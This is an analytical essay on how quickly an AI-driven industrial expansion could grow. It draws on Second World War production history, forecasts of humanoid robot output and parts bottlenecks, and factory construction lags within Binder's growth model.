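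The best-known delay was at Ford's Willow Run plant, built to mass-produce the B-24 bomber. It produced almost nothing for its first two years. Drawings existed for only about 80 percent of the plane, and many contradicted one another. Aircraft companies had relied on skilled foremen to fill the gaps. Ford replaced 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. The plant eventually built bombers with very little labour, but by then the army wanted the larger B-29.

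Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, show how much a producer can improve by making the same thing many times. The first took about eight months to build, and yards later averaged about six weeks. This raised output per yard as well as per worker, because each berth could hold more ships in a year. The gain across the whole production process was smaller, because shipbuilders had moved much of the work to sheds, where they assembled large sections in advance. Potter adds that wartime improvements of this kind look so large partly because the starting point was so poor, as companies were making things they had never made before by methods they did not yet understand.

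### How much the capital stock grew

Field's estimates make it possible to separate new capital from conversion. Government-owned plant equaled about 8 percent of private manufacturing capital in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944. If private capital stayed constant, total manufacturing capital rose by 39 percent from 1941 to 1944. If private capital instead grew by 3.9 percent a year over those three years, the average rate Field calculates for 1941 to 1948 in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), the total rose by 56 percent. The doubling time was therefore between about 4.7 and 6.3 years.

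Munitions output grew 7.2-fold over the same three years. If it had grown only as fast as manufacturing capital, it would have grown about 1.5-fold. Most of the additional growth came from redirecting plants, materials and people and using them more intensively. Field thinks his figures probably understate the growth in useful capital, because the stock was becoming newer and included more equipment, but a moderate correction would not close the gap.

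Spending on facilities peaked in 1942 and had fallen by 57 percent by 1944, while munitions output nearly doubled. The Board regarded the decline as a success because it meant the country had enough plants. In an industrial explosion, by contrast, investment would have to keep growing along with output.

Capital grew slowly, but it might have grown faster if industry had made factories and equipment instead of munitions. From 1942 to 1944, the federal government spent $27 billion on facilities while industry produced $149 billion of munitions. If each dollar of that munitions output had instead added as much capital as a dollar of federal spending on facilities did, manufacturing capital would have grown about 3.5-fold in three years, doubling roughly every 20 months. This rough illustration leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that would also have had to grow, and it assumes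 that a tank plant could have made machine tools. On the other hand, it does not count anything the additional factories would have produced, although the country had nobody to staff them.

### Whether productivity rose or fell

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 10 percent over the three years. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined, with weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital. Field disputes the common description of the war as a production miracle in which industry learned to do far more with the same resources.

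Field's main explanation is the sudden change in what factories made. Companies switched from products they made well to ones they had never made. Shortages caused further losses, as firms hoarded materials and plants repeatedly stopped to wait for parts. Japan had cut off most of the natural rubber supply, and German submarines disrupted oil shipments to the East Coast. The government also gave efficiency a low priority because it wanted weapons quickly.

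Field's estimate depends heavily on which capital he counts. In his 2018 paper, he counted only private plant and found that productivity fell by 0.55 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. He later included government-owned plant and found a fall of 1.4 percent a year. Including it makes capital grow faster, and that faster growth, multiplied by capital's weight of 0.3, accounts for the whole difference. Counting government-owned plant seems right for the war years, when companies were using it, but is more debatable for 1948, when much of the equipment was too specialized to be useful.

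The other difficulty is measuring changes in the price of weapons. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth less than three B-24s, part of the extra cost was waste, and counting all of it as output would overstate output per worker. There was no market to show how much more a B-29 was worth. Field uses consumer goods prices instead, which he admits is questionable but considers better than the alternatives. He is more confident in the comparison between 1941 and 1948, which he counts as peacetime years, than in the yearly changes during the war.

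Robert Gordon, an economist and author of a long history of American growth, counters that people do not forget what they have learned, and that what people learned in shipyards applied to all of manufacturing. Field replies that most of the learning was about particular products, which factories soon stopped making. He also notes that manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year between 1949 and 1973, compared with more than 3 percent between 1929 and 1941. Rockoff accepts Field's account of the decline but suspects that wartime success made engineers and managers more willing to try new things, an effect that would be hard to measure.

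Evidence from individual plants gives more support to the idea that plants learned from experience. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) uses monthly records from American aircraft plants to test whether higher demand made them more productive. Earlier studies compared output with experience, but the government gave more orders to plants it expected to do well, so productivity could have caused experience rather than the reverse. Ilzetzki therefore uses shifts in demand that came from changes in military strategy. When the military wanted more bombers, for example, demand rose for every bomber plant, whether or not it was improving.

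In the 2023 discussion version, Ilzetzki finds that each additional 1 percent of demand raised a typical plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The effect over the following year was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were already using their equipment or workers heavily. These plants changed their methods, sent more work to subcontractors and did more to reduce absenteeism. If the one-third figure held for a 15-fold rise in demand, productivity would increase about 2.5-fold, close to the rise in airframe output per worker. But the figure describes the effect of much smaller changes, so the match could be luck.

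These plant records cover standard aircraft as they left the production line, so they exclude the labour that modification centers spent installing late design changes. Potter reports that the centers used 25 to 50 percent of all the labour that went into military aircraft, often very inefficiently. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have been work that moved to the centers.

Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. A plant may get better every month at making one bomber, then lose most of that gain when the military orders a different one. If companies keep changing products, costs can fall on every production line while manufacturing as a whole becomes less productive. Field illustrates this with the switch from the B-24 to the B-29.

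Binder's changeover implies a modest penalty. If a tenth of the new sector's output were lost this way, the first doubling in the two-part model would take 5.0 years instead of 4.5. The loss could be worse in the first year or two, while plants retooled. It could also be worse today, because much of the growth in machinery would come from companies making unfamiliar products.

### What would carry over to an automated economy

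Robots could ease a labour shortage like the wartime one, but they would have to be built first. The armed forces took nearly ten million people just as factories needed them, and by 1944 the Board considered manpower the only really tight resource. Over three years, 880,000 people joined the airframe industry. If one robot does the work of about four workers, as Binder estimates, replacing them would take roughly 220,000 robots and cost $6.6 billion. That is under 1 percent of the value of wartime aircraft, which Potter puts at $800 billion in 2024 dollars, so the cost would hardly matter if manufacturers could already supply that many robots.

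Unused labor and factory capacity made it easier to expand production in the early war years, and today's economy has fewer unemployed people. AI could free office workers for physical jobs, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, and many plants could run more shifts. But manufacturing is a much smaller part of the American economy than it was in 1941, so there is less to convert. China now resembles wartime America more closely in this respect than the United States does.

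War producers also had a guaranteed buyer for almost everything they made. Most aircraft contracts repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee, and the government owned most of the plants, so a manufacturer that expanded too far lost little. Private investors in an automated economy would have no such guarantee. The slow orders of 1940 suggest that unsettled contract terms can delay production even when a country fears for its safety. A government that treated industrial growth as a race could offer similar guarantees and use similar powers.

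The war economy required little growth in its largest industries. Munitions output rose sevenfold with only 8 percent more steel, which is possible only while the growing sector is small compared with its suppliers. An industrial explosion would soon need steel and electricity output to double, then double again. Aluminium is a better precedent because US capacity more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943, doubling about every 18 months. But in 1941, aluminium output was only about half a percent of steel output by weight.

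Factories could keep learning for longer in an automated economy than they did in the war. Shipyards and bomber plants closed or changed products once they became good at their work, while an expanding economy would need machine tools, motors and robots for many years. AI systems could also copy an improvement from one plant to all the others, whereas wartime companies had to redraw plans and train new workers. Frequent redesigns would undo some of this advantage, and early robots would probably change as often as wartime aircraft did.

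The war gives the most support to premise 3. War output rose from 9 to 40 percent of national product in two years, while consumption barely changed. In Binder's two-part model, a 40 percent share from the start would shorten the first doubling to 2.8 years, from 4.5 years at his 13 percent cap. A determined government could probably redirect output faster than that cap allows, though no economy could divert 40 percent on the first day, and converting shops and offices to supply machine tools would be harder than converting car plants to supply tanks.

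## How fast robot production could rise

Robot making is a small industry today, as aircraft making was in 1939, so its output could multiply many times before the wider economy ran short of steel or electricity to supply it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how far output could rise. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, but that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers still run the expansion.

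Their estimates for 2025 cover five kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière don't expect humanoid output to keep doubling every six months, which would bring it to about 75 million in 2031, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work. The trend still has some value as a guide, because makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, which could keep output growing quickly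 if the robots became useful.

Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, which companies buy for inspection and security, but their total may be too high. They estimate that the Chinese company Unitree has about 40 percent of the market, or some 32,000 quadrupeds in 2025. Unitree sold only a little over 33,000 in the three years from 2023 to 2025, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树科技人形机器人去年出货量全球第一* (2026).

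### Company figures for 2026

World humanoid output in the first half of 2026 was close to the 21,000 predicted by the six-month trend. AgiBot, another Chinese company, says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in those months, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint puts that at 43.1 percent of the world total, which implies about 22,500 worldwide. Unitree shipped about 5,900, or 31 percent of the world total, according to iFeng's *宇树科技人形机器人累计下线约18000台，2026上半年全球市占率31%* (2026), which implies about 19,000 worldwide.

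The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a humanoid. UBTech's interim report for the same six months lists 16,123 humanoids sold, more than AgiBot and Unitree combined, but only 921 of them were full-size, as HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026) notes. Those 921 robots and related services brought in 46.5 percent of the company's revenue, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026). The three companies' own figures add up to nearly 32,000, so Counterpoint's count must leave out most of the small robots.

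AgiBot's production may already have stopped accelerating. The company had made 5,000 robots by the end of 2025 and 15,000 by 28 June, according to HK01. It passed 10,000 at the end of March, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), and 20,000 by September. AgiBot therefore made about 5,000 robots in each quarter, although the milestones are rounded and the last has no exact date.

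Unitree announced in August that it had made about 18,000 humanoids in total. The May figure of 11,000 covers only one model, the G1, so subtracting it from the total does not give the company's production over those three months, which iFeng puts at 7,000. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that third-quarter revenue was 70 percent higher than a year earlier. At that rate, revenue would double in 16 months. The results do not include the number of robots, and falling prices could mean that units grew faster than revenue. Hong Kong China News Agency's *宇樹科技發布科創板上市公告書* (2026) reports that Unitree's listing document attributed slower revenue growth in the first half to the company's larger size, cooling enthusiasm for the industry and stronger competition.

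Few of these robots do factory work. Universities and research institutions bought 70 to 74 percent of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025, and about 9 percent, or about 500 robots, went to industry, according to Interesting Engineering. In October 2026, Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* still described shows and research as the main uses. The Standard reports that Chinese regulators have slowed stock-market listings of humanoid makers while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand.

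Investors nevertheless expect much more growth. JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000, according to UDN's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* (2026). But it also raised the company's expected market share from 8 to 21 percent. Both forecasts imply a little over 500,000 humanoids worldwide, so the increase comes almost entirely from Unitree's larger expected share. Unitree would need new plants to sell 111,000 humanoids a year. It plans capacity for up to 30,000 robots a year and another factory for about 20,000, according to UDN's *衝刺A股「人形機器人第一股」！宇樹科技8月10日啟動科創板申購* (2026).

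### Turning car factories over to robots

Todd estimates how many robots industry could make if they were good enough to replace human workers and car companies converted their plants, as they did in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg, as much as 1.7 billion robots of 80 kg. He assumes the conversion would halve this capacity, leaving 0.84 billion robots a year. He rounds this to a billion and thinks industry might reach that rate in under five years.

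The calculation assumes that a plant can make about nine robots in place of each car, but floor space suggests a ratio closer to one. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, and Denain and Rivière estimate 0.09 for humanoids. At those rates, all the world's car factories could make about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Even this is optimistic, because the 0.09 estimate is based on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, and assumes that it reaches 60 percent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab now makes between 150 and 500.

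A kilogram of robot also takes more work than a kilogram of car, because a humanoid packs dozens of motorised joints into a small body. A reader of Todd's post argued that a robot needs precise parts and careful calibration, unlike a car, which is simple and tolerates large errors. The reader compared robots with surgical robots and the chambers used in chip making, which cost about $3 million each, and expected it to take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. That comparison looks too pessimistic now that Unitree has made thousands of humanoids and sells one for $13,500.

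The same reader's point about suppliers is harder to answer. A car plant mostly assembles parts from other companies, which buy from further layers of suppliers, often spread across a whole region. Converting the assembly plant does little unless those companies convert too. The nearest thing to a real test is Tesla, which is installing production lines for its Optimus humanoid in a California building where it used to make cars. In July 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts that everything on the robot was new and that "there is no existing supply chain" for it, according to Interesting Engineering. At that point Tesla had not disclosed making any robots on the new lines.

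McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that humanoids and electric cars have considerable overlap in parts, but not in the sensors that measure force and touch, which no mass-market product uses in a comparable form. McKinsey also says that suppliers won't build high-volume lines for humanoid parts while demand is low, which keeps the parts expensive and demand low. A surge in demand would give suppliers a reason to build those lines, but there would still be no existing mass production of comparable sensors to draw on, at least at first.

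Todd offers his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct them. If companies can't use car factories, he estimates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years with output doubling every year. It would take 44 years at 30 percent annual growth, a pace many large companies have sustained.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Todd with his own guesses. He imagined a repeat of the Second World War in which everyone thought humanoid robots were the key to victory. After a brief look at some data, he thought combat aircraft production had perhaps risen tenfold in one or two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed from this that robot production could rise from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years.

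Kokotajlo's own description of the war doesn't support that guess. A tenfold rise in one or two years, followed by annual doubling, would multiply output by 80 to 160 in five years, bringing robot production to about a million a year. The 64-fold wartime rise in the weight of American aircraft would bring it to only 640,000. Reaching a billion would take a tenfold rise in each of the five years, and Todd, who broadly agreed with Kokotajlo, conceded that wartime production had not risen quite that fast. Kokotajlo also guessed that production could reach a billion within about a year if superintelligent AI ran the whole effort, but that assumes AI beyond human level.

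### How demand surges changed growth

Denain and Rivière use the war more carefully, comparing how fast yearly output of each of several products grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubles in a year. The last column is the multiplier after the rise divided by the multiplier before it.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
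| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, which excludes the highest figure, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. The drone figure is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which production grew from small workshops to over 2 million drones a year.

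Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots by multiplying it by the current annual growth factor for each kind. Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or 2.3, each year. A speed-up of 1.4 raises this factor to 3.2, and a speed-up of 2.2 raises it to 5.1. Output that grows by a factor M each year doubles every 12·ln 2/ln M months, so quadruped output would double every 5 to 7 months. Denain and Rivière report 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

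For humanoids, they suppose the surge comes at the end of 2027, when makers produce about 200,000 a year and growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. Three years of faster growth would bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

This method probably overstates growth in humanoid production. It assumes that an industry already growing fast, largely because it is tiny, would speed up by the same factor as one that was barely growing. A simpler approach is to assume that humanoid production would grow as fast as other products did when their production surged. Starting from 200,000 a year, three years of growth at the pace of artillery shells would bring production to 1 million a year, the pace of fighter planes to 4.4 million, and the pace of American tanks to 18 million.

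There are also reasons to expect faster growth than in wartime. A robot that could do most manual work would be worth far more to buyers than any product in the table, so companies would have a strong incentive to remove every obstacle. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which private buyers cannot do.

### The parts that would run out first

Past growth can't show which part of a robot would run short, so Denain and Rivière also count components. They divide the world's yearly production of each part by the number one robot needs to find how many robots current suppliers could support. Supplies of cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring could easily support at least ten times today's robot output, but precision reducers would run short first.

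A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Humanoids typically contain 20 to 40 reducers. The design Denain and Rivière use needs six planetary reducers, in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, often in the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year (3 million divided by 6, or 2 million divided by 4).

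The table gives the limit for each of the scarcer parts and how many times production would have to multiply to supply Todd's 0.84 billion robots.

| Part | Humanoids a year from present supply | Increase needed for 0.84 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 1,700 times |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 840 times |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 680 times |
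| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 560 times |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | 340 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 225 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 190 times |

These limits assume that robots get the world's whole supply, but other buyers would keep some of it, including makers of the industrial arms that robot factories need. Better hands would lower the limits further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers did the same, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Simple grippers would avoid this, and early jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing may not need anything better. However, the true supply is probably larger than the table shows, because public data on parts such as servo motors and screws is poor.

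Reducer production is easier to expand than chip production because the gears need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require a clean room. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems still has 80 to 85 percent of the market for strain wave reducers, but the Chinese company Leaderdrive has grown from almost nothing to about 10 percent in a few years, according to Interesting Engineering. Leaderdrive is investing in capacity for another million reducers a year. Denain and Rivière's figures imply about 12 per humanoid, so the added capacity would supply about 80,000 robots a year.

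On present plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a surge in demand, they consider 10 to 30 times today's output plausible. This second estimate is a judgement, because none of their historical cases involves a precision part. If output had doubled by the time the surge began, it would then have to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 each year. American fighter production grew faster than that during the war, so the estimate seems reasonable, though reaching 30 times would leave little room for delay.

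Building new factories would take much of the first year. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies would need about 110 million square feet of factory space to make 10 million humanoids a year, about as much as 20 of Tesla's largest plants. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Companies could train these small workforces during construction.

Their final estimate for a surge at the end of 2027 is lower than the estimate based on past surges, because it accounts for this delay and the limited supply of reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple designs without dexterous hands. For quadrupeds, which need fewer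 small reducers, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting hard limits, because makers can expand without special factories.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates range from millions of robots to a billion, but they measure different things from different starting points.

| Estimate | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
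| Todd | Car industry converts | Up to a billion a year in under 5 years |
| Denain and Rivière | 200,000 a year, human workforce | 5–10 million a year after 3 years |
| Binder | Almost no robots, full automation | 20 million in use after about 4 years |
| Timothy B. Lee | Working prototype with human abilities | 100 million to a billion in use after 10–20 years |

Binder's figure comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, where, if plants run round the clock, the number of robots in use passes 20 million around year 4 and reaches hundreds of millions by year 8. He finds this broadly similar to Epoch's range for yearly production. Because Binder's figure counts robots in use, a closer comparison is with the total number of robots that Epoch's scenario would produce. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, makers would have built 4.5 to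 7.5 million robots by then. After a fourth year of the same growth, the total would be 13 to 28 million, with Binder's 20 million in the middle.

The match between Binder's and Epoch's results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the differences between their models partly cancel out. Binder's economy is fully automated from the first day and builds capacity without delay, which should make it faster than Epoch's, but it starts with almost no robots. His model also has no separate industry for reducers, so it can't be used to test for a shortage of these gears. Epoch's count does cover them for the first few years, and it suggests that a shortage would delay his robots but not stop them.

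On these assumptions, robot output would reach Todd's billion a year much later. It would have to double another six or seven times from 5 or 10 million a year at the end of 2030. At one doubling a year, it would get there around 2037, roughly ten years after the surge began. To get there in Todd's five years, suppliers would have to multiply reducer output 1,700-fold, or about 4.4 times every year. That is close to the fastest growth in Epoch's table, and they would have to sustain it until reducers were a giant industry.

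Lee's estimate, from his conversation with Cotra, implies rapid growth even though it sounds the slowest. Going from 10,000 robots to between 100 million and a billion over 10 to 20 years would take 13 to 17 doublings, each lasting 7 to 18 months. He differs from the others mainly because he thinks the prototype doesn't exist yet. He points to Waymo, whose self-driving cars work but will still take years to replace most taxis.

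None of the estimates from human-run industry accounts for robots building robots. Denain and Rivière leave this out because it would matter only once many capable robots were at work. They expect that robots would then speed up factory construction and parts production, and supply data for training better robots.

Labour would become scarce as robot production grew, as a rough calculation shows. At $30,000 each, 10 million robots a year would cost $300 billion. If half of that pays for labour throughout the supply chain, as Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate for physical capital in general, and a worker costs $70,000 a year, production would take about 2 million people. The world could supply that many, especially if AI freed office workers and directed them in factories. Making 100 million robots a year would take 21 million people, more than worked in all of American manufacturing,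 mining and construction in 1943. Todd's 0.84 billion would take 180 million. Cheaper robots would reduce these numbers, and lower wages would raise them, since each dollar would then pay for more people.

Robots would therefore add little to the growth of robot production while makers were building a few million a year, because makers would be short of reducers and finished factories. Robots could still help by working nights and by building plants in countries where construction workers are scarce. In Epoch's scenario, output would pass 10 million a year three or four years after the surge began, and from then on makers that relied on people to expand would find it steadily harder to hire them. By then they would have built enough robots to take over the work. If one robot replaced four workers, half a million robots could do the work behind 10 million new robots a year, and even at half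 of human speed, a million would be enough.

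## How long factories, power plants and equipment take to build

An economy that doubles every year and takes a year to build a factory must always have as many factories under construction as in operation. The steel and machines in the unfinished factories produce nothing. The construction lag is the average time between spending resources on new capital and the start of production. How much it affects growth depends on actual build times, and the best-known figure for a fast factory is wrong.

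### Tesla's Shanghai plant

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai car plant as an example of best practice and says it was built in 168 days. The subheading of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) similarly gives 168 working days "from permits to a finished plant," but the article itself says that period ended when the electricity was connected. Yicai Global's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up* and the car-industry site Gasgoo both apply the figure only to the power supply, counting from Tesla's formal application.

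At five days a week, 168 working days is nearly eight months. Lin (2019), in *Lingang New Area aims to be world-class trade zone*, reports that the power line took less than six months, almost half the usual time for a project of that size. Both figures can be right if paperwork and planning took the first two months.

The plant itself took longer. Tesla won the lease on the land on 17 October 2018, got a construction permit at the end of December and broke ground on 7 January 2019. It received an acceptance certificate on 19 August, just over seven months after breaking ground, and announced trial production on 23 October, nine and a half months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière give eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, which is closer to the certificate date. Local officials count 12 months, apparently because they start from when Tesla got the land.

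Even nine and a half months is fast, given that Tesla's land contract allowed 30 months for construction. But the plant opened far below full production. In early 2020 it made about 1,000 cars a week on one shift, although Tesla had designed the first phase for about 5,000. By the end of that year it was making 8,000 a week.

### China and Western countries

Tesla later built a battery plant in Shanghai at a similar speed. It got its construction permit on 13 May 2024 and broke ground ten days later, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla energy storage plant breaks ground* (2024). Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* reports that production began on 11 February 2025, less than nine months after groundbreaking.

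Tesla has been much slower outside China. In Texas, it started building in July 2020, produced a few cars before the end of 2021 and made its first deliveries in April 2022. Its plant near Berlin took from 2019 to March 2022, and Tesla spent the last part of that time waiting for the state government's final approval. Tesla was making much the same product in all three places, so technology explains little of the difference.

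Larger and more complex projects take years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long an AI company has to wait for different kinds of new capacity. The table combines those estimates with Denain and Rivière's figures for factories.

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Factory in China, at best | 6–9 months |
| Factory in China, usually | 10–12 months |
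| Factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Refit of an American car plant | 6–10 months |
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Nuclear reactors take even longer to build, and build times vary just as much between countries. The fifth reactor at Fuqing, in China, took five years and eight months from first concrete in May 2015 to commercial service in January 2021. The third reactor at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, took ten years and four months, from March 2013 to July 2023.

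Refitting is the exception to the Western pattern of slow construction. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. A new plant in China takes about as long to build, so there is less reason to refit an old one there. All else equal, an industrial explosion would start sooner in China, while an American one would at first depend heavily on converting existing plants.

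### What AI labour could shorten

Every project involves getting permission, waiting for deliveries, doing the physical work, and making the finished plant run properly. AI would help with each of these to a different degree.

No physical limit prevents an official from granting a permit in a day. AI could draft applications and environmental studies within hours and answer objections as they arrived. It could not shorten a legally fixed consultation period, such as the ten working days that Shanghai gave the public to comment on Tesla's plant. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek was most surprised by how little time Chinese regulators took. In a later part of his series, Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory and administrative time. This assumes much more than capable AI, because governments would have to agree to it.

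Robots could speed up physical work more. American building sites operate for about 40 of the week's 168 hours. Suppose a factory takes 24 months to build, including six months of waiting that extra labour can't shorten. Working around the clock could cut the other 18 months to a little over four, bringing the total to about ten. Chinese builders already achieve roughly that. Tesla's contractors in Shanghai worked several shifts a day, so robots would save less time compared with them than with a typical Western crew. Binder thinks robot crews with good logistics could put up industrial buildings in three to six months.

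Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water, which adding workers doesn't speed up. Precast concrete needs about two weeks to cure, and furnace linings also have to cure before use. Much of this curing can overlap with other work, for example when builders cast parts elsewhere while they prepare the ground, so it sets a minimum construction time of weeks rather than years.

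Commissioning is harder to speed up, especially in chip factories. A wafer of advanced chips takes about 90 days to process. Engineers then measure the faulty chips, adjust the process and try again. Four consecutive rounds take about a year, even if the analysis takes no time. Engineers can test many settings in each round or check a few steps without finishing the wafer, and AI might learn more from each test. However, each full trial would still take about 90 days.

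*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who works on chip yields, makes a similar distinction. The engineer thinks AI could do the work of process, equipment and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster and plan a factory about ten times faster. But the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits take four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including set-up. Faster engineering would shorten the gaps between these steps more than the steps themselves.

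Binder similarly gives 19 industries an extra lag for commissioning, including mining, metals, chemicals, chip making and electric power, and assumes AI would cut that lag to about a third of its length. This seems reasonable because commissioning is mostly finding and fixing faults, but it looks optimistic for chips, where so much of the time is spent waiting for wafers.

### How a lag slows growth

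Suppose each unit of capital in use makes a units of new capital a year, and each new unit starts work L years after the economy spends resources on it. The capital that starts work today then depends on how much was in use L years ago:

dK/dt = a·K(t − L).

If capital grows steadily at rate g, the stock L years ago was e^(−gL) times today's. Substituting this gives

g = a·e^(−gL).

The growth rate g appears on both sides of the equation, so one finds it by trial and error. Take a = 0.79, Binder's rate for round-the-clock operation with robots and computing at their central cost. If the lag L is half a year, g is about 0.59, because e^(−0.295) is 0.745 and 0.79 × 0.745 is 0.59. The economy then doubles in 1.2 years, compared with 0.9 years with no lag. With a lag of two years, g falls to 0.37 and doubling takes 1.9 years.

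A lag reduces growth by a larger share in a fast-growing economy because the economy grows more while the new capital sits idle. A two-year lag lowers growth by only about 6 percent at an ordinary rate of 0.03 a year, but by more than half at 0.79. An economy growing at 0.59 a year would be nearly 30 times larger by the time a reactor like Fuqing's opened, so the reactor would add very little to it.

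For the same reason, better production methods bring smaller gains when lags are long. With a two-year lag, doubling *a* from 0.79 to 1.58 raises the growth rate only from 0.37 to 0.54. Cutting the lag to one year while keeping *a* at 0.79 raises the growth rate to 0.49.

### Binder's results

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses separate lags for structures and for all other capital. Structures and other capital each make up about half of the total in a fast-growing economy. The table gives the yearly growth rate for each combination of lags, starting from 0.79.

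| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Setting both to half a year gives 0.58, almost exactly the same as the one-line formula. The model also corrects for a small overlap, because prices already include the cost of waiting at today's interest rates. At 5 percent interest, a two-year lag adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory.

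These lags are not building times. Binder takes the effective lag as about half the building time, because builders commit resources gradually. In a six-month project the foundations wait six months, but the last fittings hardly wait at all, so the average is three. His main estimate uses an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment, so it allows a year to put up a building. This is an ordinary time for a Chinese factory, and his mistake about the 168 days therefore does little damage to the estimate. (Part 1's final rate of 0.59 also includes more expensive mining and energy, so its match with the half-year result above is a coincidence.)

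The halving rule leaves out the time between a plant's completion and its normal operation, when all of its capital is waiting. If Tesla spent evenly over the nine and a half months before trial production at its Shanghai plant, its capital waited about five months on average. The plant took about two more months to reach 1,000 cars a week. If output then rose steadily through 2020, it passed the designed 5,000 a week around July, which adds about three more months on average. On these assumptions, the effective lag was around ten months, twice what the rule implies. The pandemic and the single shift account for some of that, but any new plant with unfamiliar machinery would need some time to reach full output.

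Binder deals with this in a later calculation by adding the commissioning lags and giving each industry its own building time. He uses the fastest times anyone has achieved and gets a growth rate of 0.68. By the formula, a fall from 0.79 to 0.68 corresponds to an average lag of only about 11 weeks.

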